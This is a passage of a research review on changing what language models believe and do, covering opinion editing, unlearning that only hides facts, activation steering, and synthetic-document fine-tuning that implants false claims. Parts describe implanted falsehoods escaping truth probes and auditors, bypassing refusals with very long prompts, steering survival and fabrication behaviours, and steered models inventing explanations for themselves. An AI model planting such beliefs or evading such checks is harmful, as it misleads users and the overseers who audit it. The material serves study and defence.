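Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, tried to reverse what models report about the views of public figures. One edit makes a model claim that Donald Trump supports higher taxes on the wealthy. Their dataset covers 2,178 recorded positions of 261 US public figures on 19 types of issue. They tested eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They scored each answer from 0 to 2, with 1 for stating the target opinion and 2 for also giving consistent evidence.

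ROME scored 0.99 on Llama and 1.30 on Mistral, so it usually changed the stated opinion but often not the evidence. In one case, Mistral stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership and then described her work on an assault weapons ban. The edited Llama model chose the target opinion in 94.5% of plain multiple-choice questions, but only 33.0% of the time when it had to analyse the evidence first.

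The edits also changed Llama's answers about opinions they did not target. Its score for giving the original view fell from 1.73 to 0.08 on questions about the same person's other opinions, and from 1.74 to 0.75 on questions about other people's views on the same issue.

The weak evidence offers only limited protection against misuse. When the researchers included supporting evidence in the edit, ROME's scores rose to 1.64 on Llama and 1.76 on Mistral, and the models cited invented statements and articles. Scores on general reasoning tests hardly changed, so those tests wouldn't reveal the manipulation. Questions about the same politician's other views still might reveal it, because scores on those questions remained low, at 0.29 on Llama.

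### Deleted facts that come back

Researchers use unlearning to try to remove information from a model, such as private data or dangerous technical knowledge. A model that no longer gives the answer may have lost the information, or may only have been trained not to produce it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and other methods to delete facts from models such as GPT-J. They could still recover the deleted answers up to 38% of the time by examining the model's internal layers or rephrasing the question.

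Further training provides a stricter test. Suppose a developer has tried to remove 200 unrelated facts from a model. An evaluator retrains the model on 100 of them and asks about the other 100. Because the facts are unrelated, the model can't infer the second group from the first, so if it answers those questions correctly, the information must still have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024) ran this test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. The retrained models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on facts learned in their original training, so the methods tested had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning can look more robust than it is when researchers teach a model new facts and then try to remove them. A failure to recover facts would be weaker evidence that they were gone, since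 another form of training might still recover them.

### What else should change?

All these tests depend on someone knowing which answers an edited model should give. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the right answers are often unclear. Philosophers have long studied the same problem under the name "belief revision", which is how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new.

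An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome implies that the tower is in Italy, but it gives no source or context to establish whether someone moved it there or Gustave Eiffel's company built it there. Only the second would change the history of the 1889 Paris exhibition. Hase and colleagues use the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no agreed way to assign the probabilities.

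The right conclusion for a model to draw also depends on its existing beliefs, so an odd answer after an edit may reflect an unusual background belief rather than a failed edit. A language model may not even have a single set of beliefs to revise. If it imitates many authors, an edit may change what it writes in one author's voice but not in another's. Hase and colleagues add that most tests change true answers to false ones, while most users want to correct errors, which earlier work found harder.

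To get a clear standard, the researchers trained a small language model from scratch on sentences about a partly artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, a person who studied at a school of architecture is probably an architect. The researchers could then use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how every probability should change after an edit. If 70% of the school's graduates were architects and nothing else were known about a person, an edit that made them a graduate should raise the probability of "architect" to about 70%. The edited models' probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones.

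## Steering a model's activations, from 2022

Steering changes a model's associations without touching its weights. While the model runs, extra code adds a vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

new h = h + λs

Here h is the activation, s is the steering vector and the multiplier λ sets the strength. The later layers process the altered activation with their usual weights. If s points in the direction the model uses for a concept, the output of these layers changes much as if the text had brought up that concept.

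Activation steering assumes that models represent concepts as directions, as word2vec appeared to do, and that a position further along a direction represents more of the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) traces the method's early history. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences. In 2023, Turner and colleagues showed that subtraction alone could produce a useful vector. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and used the difference to make a model's text more positive.

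### Averaging over many contrasts

A vector from a single pair of texts also picks up whatever else differs between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Their method, usually shortened to CAA, works as follows:

1. Collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the target behaviour and the other shows its opposite. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.
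2. Run the model on each question twice, once with the letter of each answer already filled in.
3. Record the activation at that letter, in one layer.
4. Subtract the second activation from the first for each question, and average the differences.
5. When the model answers a new question, add λ times this average at every position after the user's prompt.

The formula for the vector is

s = (1/n) Σ [h(question i, matching answer) − h(question i, opposite answer)]

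where n is the number of questions. The two runs differ only in the final letter, so most of what the question itself contributes cancels out. The matching answer has to be A about as often as B, or the vector will partly represent the letter.

The researchers chose the layer by trying every one with multipliers of −1 and 1. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-weight version. They chose the range of multipliers by reading the output, because large values made the text worse. Building a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

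The same arithmetic can reduce the gender component of the activation for "nurse". Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first of which represents gender, and each pair of contrasting texts describes the same worker as "she" and as "he". Three pairs give the differences (4, 1), (3, −1) and (5, 0), which average to s = (4, 0). If the activation for "nurse" is (3, 4), adding s with a multiplier of −0.5 moves it to (1, 4) and lowers its cosine with the gender direction from 0.60 to 0.24.

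Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. The table shows the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour, for five of the behaviours in the 13-billion-parameter version. The last two columns show results with a system prompt that encourages the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt alone | Prompt and vector |
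|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Making up facts | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Flattering the user | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Steering often added to the effect of the prompt. But adding the flattery vector slightly lowered the probability of a flattering answer, and the refusal vector did not help once the prompt asked for refusals. With only 50 questions per behaviour, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

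### Removing a direction instead

The counterpart to adding a vector is to remove whatever part of the activation lies along it, with the same projection that researchers used on word vectors in 2016:

new h = h − ((h · s) / (s · s)) s

Adding and removing treat words differently, as the gender example shows:

| Word | Original activation | After adding −0.5s | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
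| nurse | (3, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |
| carpenter | (−2, 4) | (−4, 4) | (0, 4) |
| mother | (4, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |

Adding the vector makes "nurse" more neutral but pushes "carpenter" further towards male. CAA adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists as one of the method's main limitations. Removal adjusts to each activation, but it also takes the gender out of "mother", which a good edit should leave unchanged.

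Removal also assumes that zero is neutral. If the "she" texts averaged 6 on the first coordinate and the "he" texts averaged 2, an activation of 0 would lie beyond the male average. One remedy is to measure from the midpoint between the two averages, μ, and subtract only the distance from there:

new h = h − (((h − μ) · s) / (s · s)) s

### Sparse autoencoders and Golden Gate Claude

CAA needs someone to choose a concept and write examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead extracts thousands or millions of directions from activations that nobody has labelled. It is a small network with two steps, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write as

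z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

The first step turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, z, using the function σ to set small values to zero. The second step computes x̂, an approximation of x, from z. Training minimises |x − x̂|² plus a penalty for every nonzero entry of z, so the network learns to represent each activation with few nonzero entries. Each entry is called a feature, and the matching row of W₂ is its direction. Researchers then label the features, usually by having another language model describe the texts that activate them.

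To steer with a feature, they clamp it, which means fixing its value at a chosen number α. They also add back the error x − x̂, so that the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction doesn't alter anything else. Because the second step is linear, the whole procedure reduces to

new x = x + (α − z(f)) d(f)

where z(f) is the feature's current value and d(f) is its direction. If the feature stands at 2 and α is 10, clamping adds eight times the direction, and if it already stands at 10, clamping adds nothing. Clamping therefore avoids the problem that adding a fixed vector caused for "carpenter".

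The best-known public demonstration ran for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. Anthropic increased the feature's activation and let the public talk to the modified model. When someone asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

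Anthropic called this a precise change to the model's activations and contrasted it with a system prompt that tells Claude to pretend. The change targeted one feature, but the bridge came up in answers to most questions. The demonstration shows that a feature can control what a model writes, but a company correcting one association would need a change with much narrower effects.

### Persona vectors

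In July 2025, Chen and colleagues applied difference-of-means steering to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their pipeline starts with only a plain-language description of a trait. It automatically generates responses with and without the trait, then subtracts the average activation without it from the average with it to get a persona vector. Adding this vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it suppresses the trait, which could help when fine-tuning has accidentally shifted a model's character.

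Persona vectors can also be used to track a trait without steering the model, by measuring how far each activation extends along the vector and checking for a rise. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found that the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the activation at a token indicates whether the behaviour is present there. Later researchers built ten vectors, one for each end of the five traits in a standard model of human personality, and found that they could combine traits by adding and subtracting the vectors.

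### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can fail on individual inputs even when its average effect is positive. Suppose it changes the score for the desired answer by +3, +2, −1 and −0.5 on four questions. The average change is about +0.9, but the score fell on two of them.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such cases in 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. For each question, they subtracted the model's raw score for the opposite answer from its raw score for the matching one, and measured how fast this difference grew as the multiplier rose from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, the difference fell instead of growing for almost half the questions.

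Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was A, others when it was B, and the model was generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". The researchers had balanced the letters and words in the training data, but this did not remove the problem.

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts after building the vectors, for example by adding an instruction that discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer before the change mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But vectors transferred less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This is inconvenient, because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

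*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found a similar failure rate. Across 36 datasets, steering shifted Llama 2 7B's output the wrong way for about a third of inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. The researchers also wrote the training prompts in seven different ways. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but worked about equally well on average. The fact that a vector works is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept.

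### Predicting which concepts will steer

Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models they tested (rank correlation 0.77). This suggested that something in the training examples might predict whether steering would succeed. In his thesis, Braun measured how closely the differences between paired activations align, using the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector.

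In the nurse example, the three differences have an average cosine of 0.97 with s. Suppose instead there were two pairs, with differences (1, 4) and (1, −4). Their average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of only 0.24 with that average. Adding (1, 0) would reproduce little of the change that separates "she" from "he" in either pair.

Across the 36 datasets, steering tended to have larger effects and move fewer inputs the wrong way when agreement was higher and when the two groups of activations were more clearly separated along the steering direction. Vectors for steerable behaviours also stabilised with fewer examples, though about 150 pairs were enough for most datasets. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. His experiments used a single model from 2023.

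Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |s|² / (total variance of the matching activations + total variance of the opposite activations)

If the two averages are 4 apart, the ratio is 8 when the variances sum to 2, but 0.5 when they sum to 32. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which corresponds to about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Braun's agreement measure predicted steerability nearly as well.

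To find out why the ratio works, the researchers built artificial activations by combining a known concept direction with other features chosen at random. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. It correlated only weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33) and not at all with how much the features' directions overlapped. These results suggest that a concept is steerable when the examples are clean enough to recover its direction.

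That explanation comes from an artificial setting in which such a direction exists by design. The results for real models are correlations, and they cover only multiple-choice answers. The ratio is still useful because anyone who has built a steering vector already has the activations needed to calculate it and can discard a poor vector before use.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

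Even a reliable vector is of limited use if an instruction works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on free-form answers from two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. The models had to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

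| Method | 2-billion model, layer 10 | 9-billion model, layer 20 | Average over all layers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.64 | not tested | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Prompting performed best, and its lead grew with model size. The only steering method that came close to fine-tuning was Wu and colleagues' own, which trains the vector on example answers instead of averaging activations. Steering looks worse in these results than in those of Panickssery and colleagues, largely because the tests differ. A vector that can raise the probability of the letter A may not be able to shape a whole paragraph and keep it on topic.

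Difference of means was much better at detecting concepts than at steering. Given one text with a concept and one without it, the method scored the first higher about 94% of the time, compared with 93% for asking a language model and 70% for SAE features. This supports using such vectors for monitoring, even where they steer poorly.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor feature labels. They relabelled features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature received a tag if its activity predicted which posts had that tag. On several of the sites, steering with the relabelled features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. It also included the target concept almost as often as prompting did, but scored lower overall. The pipeline kept at most the 50 best matches from each site,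 so the result may not hold for typical features. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it for research more than for products.

### Prompts and vectors on one scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that prompting and steering both shift the model's log-odds for a concept. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the concept applies to the probability that it doesn't. They are 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1.

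In the language of Bayes' rule, examples in the prompt are evidence and steering changes the prior, which is the model's starting belief before any evidence. The two then simply add up:

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the starting point without examples or steering, m is the steering multiplier, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants a and γ set how much m and N count, and α makes each further example count less than the one before. The researchers estimate all four constants from the model's behaviour.

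Suppose b = −4, a = 2, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The probability of the behaviour is then:

| | No steering | Steering with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 examples | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Either change alone raises the probability by 10 percentage points, but together they raise it by 48. Each change adds 2 to the log-odds, and an increase of that size raises the probability much more near 50% than near 0%.

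The account makes three predictions. As examples accumulate, behaviour should change slowly, then suddenly, then level off. The same S-shaped curve should appear as the steering multiplier grows. And it should be possible to calculate the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N\* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the numbers above, the switch comes at 64 examples without steering, 16 with m = 1 and 144 with m = −1.

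Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. The prompt contained up to 128 sample answers in character, and the model was then asked whether it would make a further statement. For steering strengths not used to estimate the constants, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the switching points. This matters for safety because long prompts full of harmful examples can overcome a model's training, and the formula estimates how many examples that takes and how far steering moves the threshold.

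The account describes only averages over many questions, so it is compatible with the finding that steering moves a third of individual inputs the wrong way. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The formula fails at large multipliers, where stronger steering no longer produces more of the behaviour.

### What goes wrong at high strength

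Steering most often harms text quality. In AxBench, every increase in strength made the models worse at following instructions, for every steering method tested. With steering in the earlier layers, even the target concept appeared less often beyond a certain strength. Braun suggests that this happens because a large vector pushes activations into regions the later layers were not trained on.

At moderate strengths the damage can be small. Panickssery and colleagues found little change on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with multipliers of −1 and 1. But such tests measure ability and would not reveal a change of character or opinion. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure how steering affects fluency or unrelated tasks, so a concept could be easy to steer by their ratio and still bring side effects.

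Steering can introduce unintended traits when the steering direction overlaps with the directions of other concepts. In the gender example, a vector built from texts about nurses and carpenters, instead of two descriptions of the same worker, would also include the difference between a hospital and a workshop. Some side effects are beneficial. Subtracting the flattery vector slightly improved Llama 2's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. To limit side effects, Chalnev and colleagues (2024) train a simple model to predict which SAE features a vector will activate, then design a vector that activates the target feature and as few others as possible.

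A model might also notice that someone has altered its activations and correct for it, but the reasoning models in Ou's experiment, described earlier, rarely corrected for it even after a warning. On Bigelow and colleagues' account, a single warning might be too little evidence to outweigh the altered activations, and a longer prompt might succeed. Some of the models instead invented reasons for their behaviour. This is a particular problem for anyone who steers a model to study it, for example to find out whether it suspects a test, because the model's explanation of its behaviour may be wrong.

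## Implanting beliefs by fine-tuning on synthetic documents, from 2025

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) changes an association by training the target model on thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. A language model writes these documents. Two earlier findings help explain why the method needs so many documents and why they must be varied.

Counterfactual data augmentation, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2018 to reduce gender bias, changes only the training text. A program adds a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, so "the nurse finished her shift" also appears as "the nurse finished his shift". If "nurse" occurred with "she" 90 times and with "he" 10 times, it now occurs 100 times with each. The program follows a list of word pairs, so it can also produce nonsense such as "he gave birth to twins". Most facts have no equivalent swap. Swapping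 "Paris" and "Rome" throughout a body of text would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but it would also place the Louvre in Rome and the Colosseum in Paris.

A model may learn little from a bare statement. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as the name of a fictitious film's director, and found what they called the reversal curse. Models that had seen only "A is B" could not produce A when given B, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar gap for real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The models could reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, so the problem was in what they had stored during training. Documents meant to implant a claim therefore have to present it from many directions and spell out its consequences.

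### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described the full procedure. Applied to the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it would run as follows:

1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. It might explain why Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower in Rome and what stands on the site in Paris.
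2. Summarise the description as a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list the types of document that might mention it, such as travel guides, engineering papers and news reports.
4. Turn each type into several specific ideas, and write several documents for each idea.
5. Have the language model criticise and rewrite each document, removing placeholders and contradictions.
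6. Fine-tune the target model to predict these documents token by token, as if they were more of its original training text.

The universe context addresses one of the problems that Hase and colleagues found in model editing. A one-line edit that places the tower in Rome doesn't specify whether someone moved it there or built it there, but the writer of a universe context can.

Wang and colleagues initially reported that the rewriting step greatly strengthened the implanted belief. They corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly.

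Their main experiments used 40,000 documents per claim and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also tested Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek R1, and several of OpenAI's GPT models. They checked the quality of the synthetic documents by comparing them with real news articles about events after a model's training data ended. Given the same number of tokens, models learned the news roughly as well from the synthetic documents as from the real articles.

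### Results by plausibility

By "belief", Wang and colleagues mean that a model behaves consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. How well SDF produced this depended on how strongly the claim conflicted with what the model had already learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, sorted claims into four groups, three of which match those in the earlier work:

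| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| False event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

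Wang and colleagues asked multiple-choice and open questions about each claim. In their hardest test, the model was given descriptions of both the true and the false world and had to choose the more likely one. Fine-tuned models gave the implanted answer to direct questions in every group. On the hardest test, belief fell with each step from plausible to egregious claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem but identified the law as false when given both descriptions.

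Putting the false description in the system prompt worked at least as well as SDF for plausible claims, but much worse for egregious ones. Belief in the egregious claims stayed roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing capability, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

SDF can also cover up dangerous knowledge instead of deleting it. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about hazardous topics, including how to make a poison. When they bypassed its refusals with a very long prompt, it almost always gave the false version. They did not establish whether a little further training would bring back the true version, as it did with the unlearning methods Deeb and Roger tested.

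### Belief depth and its tests

A model can repeat a claim without using it. Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and they measure it in three ways:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in related tasks. If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should write code for a smart oven accordingly, describe suitable safety rules for a commercial bakery, and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates the bakery's maintenance budget.
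- Robustness: the claim survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it over four turns.
- Internal representation: the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best. For weight editing, they split each universe context into single statements and applied AlphaEdit. For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they trained on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. In the behavioural tests, another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the true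 one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, consequences and estimates | Mostly passes | Mostly fails | Mostly passes |
| Instruction to distrust its training | Belief drops sharply | Fails | Belief drops slightly |
| Debate with another model | Often gives up the claim | Fails | Usually keeps the claim |
| Ordinary truth probe | Claim usually registers as true | Mostly fails | Claim usually registers as true |
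| Probe trained to find implanted claims | Detected | Detected | Only the most plausible claims escape |

Egregious claims were the main exception to SDF's good results. The comparison with AlphaEdit is also somewhat unfair, because AlphaEdit rewrites links between a short subject and a short object. A claim that the vote on a constitutional amendment was surprisingly narrow doesn't fit that form. Shortening each statement removes the context that connects it to the others, while keeping the context makes the vector that AlphaEdit uses to identify the subject less distinct. Adding more rewordings of each statement did not reliably help.

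Extra reasoning hardly weakened the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, reason about six implanted claims for up to about 1,200 tokens and look for contradictions. It changed its position in at most 10% of cases. One answer mentioned that cakes are commonly baked at 350°F but still chose the implanted figure of 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question firmly held beliefs, and that this could change in later models.

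They also checked whether SDF only teaches a model to pretend. An ordinary model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to examine its own reasoning. Models trained with SDF still did well when asked to do this.

### Looking for the claim inside the model

A truth probe is a linear classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. After prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. But prompted models had stopped asserting the implanted claims under pressure, so passing this probe doesn't establish a stable belief.

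They trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 true facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. They included the true implanted claims so that the probe could not just recognise anything that came from synthetic documents. All the false claims about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events, still passed as true. The probe detected most of the other false claims.

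The probe's ability to detect an implanted belief doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe responded partly to how ordinary a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than normal web pages do.

### Why claims against basic knowledge stay brittle

The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of Slocum and colleagues' measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, were much weaker predictors.

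A simplified calculation shows how a low starting point can stay hidden until someone challenges the claim. As in the earlier account of prompting and steering, suppose that evidence adds to the log-odds of a claim. Training adds 10, and a good counterargument subtracts 4:

| Claim | Log-odds before training | Probability before training | After training | After the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
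| Plausible | −2 | 0.12 | more than 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Egregious | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Both claims appear implanted until they are challenged. A real model can generate the counterarguments itself, because much of what it has learned about planets and satellites supports the inverse square law. That would explain why a model can calculate with the false law yet reject it when asked to find errors in a text.

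Training on more documents helps a model believe claims it initially considers unlikely. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Plausible claims were well established by 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones kept rising up to 40,000. Repeating documents worked less well than using new ones. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but used only 2,000 different documents, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%.

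### Variety and consistency matter more than realism

Slocum and colleagues trained models on either 40,000 varied documents or 40,000 paraphrases of a single description of a claim. The two worked about equally well when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but the paraphrases worked much less well when the model had to apply the claim to related questions. This fits the reversal curse, since paraphrases restate a claim without showing what follows from it.

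Consistency with the universe context also mattered, but the apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference. When documents opened with a line stating that they were synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, this weakened belief only in the egregious claims. The models could identify such documents as false when asked, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims.

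The researchers found a way to block the effect. They trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the model no longer stated the claim. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its normal answers.

Fine-tuning closed models on documents can require a workaround. OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only on a chatbot's replies, so Wang and colleagues presented each document as a reply to a one-word message. This implanted beliefs more strongly but damaged GPT-4o mini's general abilities. Slocum and colleagues instead wrote conversations in which the chatbot asserts the claim, which produced strong belief in GPT-4.1. Expense is a smaller obstacle, since generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

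### Claims that turn up uninvited

Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one topic can make a model bring up that topic too often. After plain SDF on a false account of a drug's approval, a model might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a short tag. They left the tag out of the error calculation during training, so the model learned to write about the topic after the tag but not to produce the tag.

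These measures did not remove every trace. When asked about "surprising beliefs", models often revealed the implanted claim, probably because the documents had presented it as surprising. This matters for researchers who use SDF to build test models with a hidden flaw, because an auditor could find the flaw through a quirk of the documents.

SDF can also shift beliefs other than the implanted ones. Truth probes on two small Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, give a first indication of how far. After SDF on false baking advice, the average probe score for statements that should have become more likely rose by 0.27 in the smaller model but fell by 0.02 in the larger one. Scores for unrelated statements also changed in the smaller model but mostly stayed the same in the larger one.

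The probes also separated plain truths from plain falsehoods less clearly. In the 8-billion-weight model, the average gap between the two groups' scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the implanted claim. Training on neutral dialogues left the gap at 0.88, but training on mathematical solutions lowered it to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause. These figures are approximate because each group had only 20 to 40 statements.

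### Reality drift

Synthetic documents often invent companies, people and products, and the model should come to treat these as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that it also starts to treat other invented things as real, which they call reality drift. They ask whether something is real or fictional, start the answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of the two words. The separation is

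average P(real) for real things − average P(real) for invented things

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) had taught each of the tested models one of four unusual behaviours, such as promoting itself or bringing up animal welfare. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After SDF, the average was 53%. The figure for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%.

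They also measured how firm the model's preferences were. They had the model choose between pairs of items from a list of 500, then fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate the probability P of preferring one item to the other. The score is the average of |2P − 1|. A pair with P = 0.9 contributes 0.8 and a pair with P = 0.5 contributes 0, so a low score means the choices are close to random.

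These are the averages for Qwen3-14B over the four behaviours, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows a remedy called grafting.

| Measure | Before SDF | Ordinary SDF | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the things the documents invent | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Separation of real from unrelated made-up things | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Separation of real things from well-known fiction | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
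| Firmness of preferences | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| General abilities and use of tools | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| Trained behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

General abilities fell by less than six points, so a developer who ran only standard capability tests could miss most of the damage. However, the figures for ordinary SDF come from training without the opening tag. Adding the tag reduced belief in unrelated made-up things from 58.8% to 27.7%, but also lowered the score for the trained behaviour by 12.8 points.

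### Grafting the change onto a finished model

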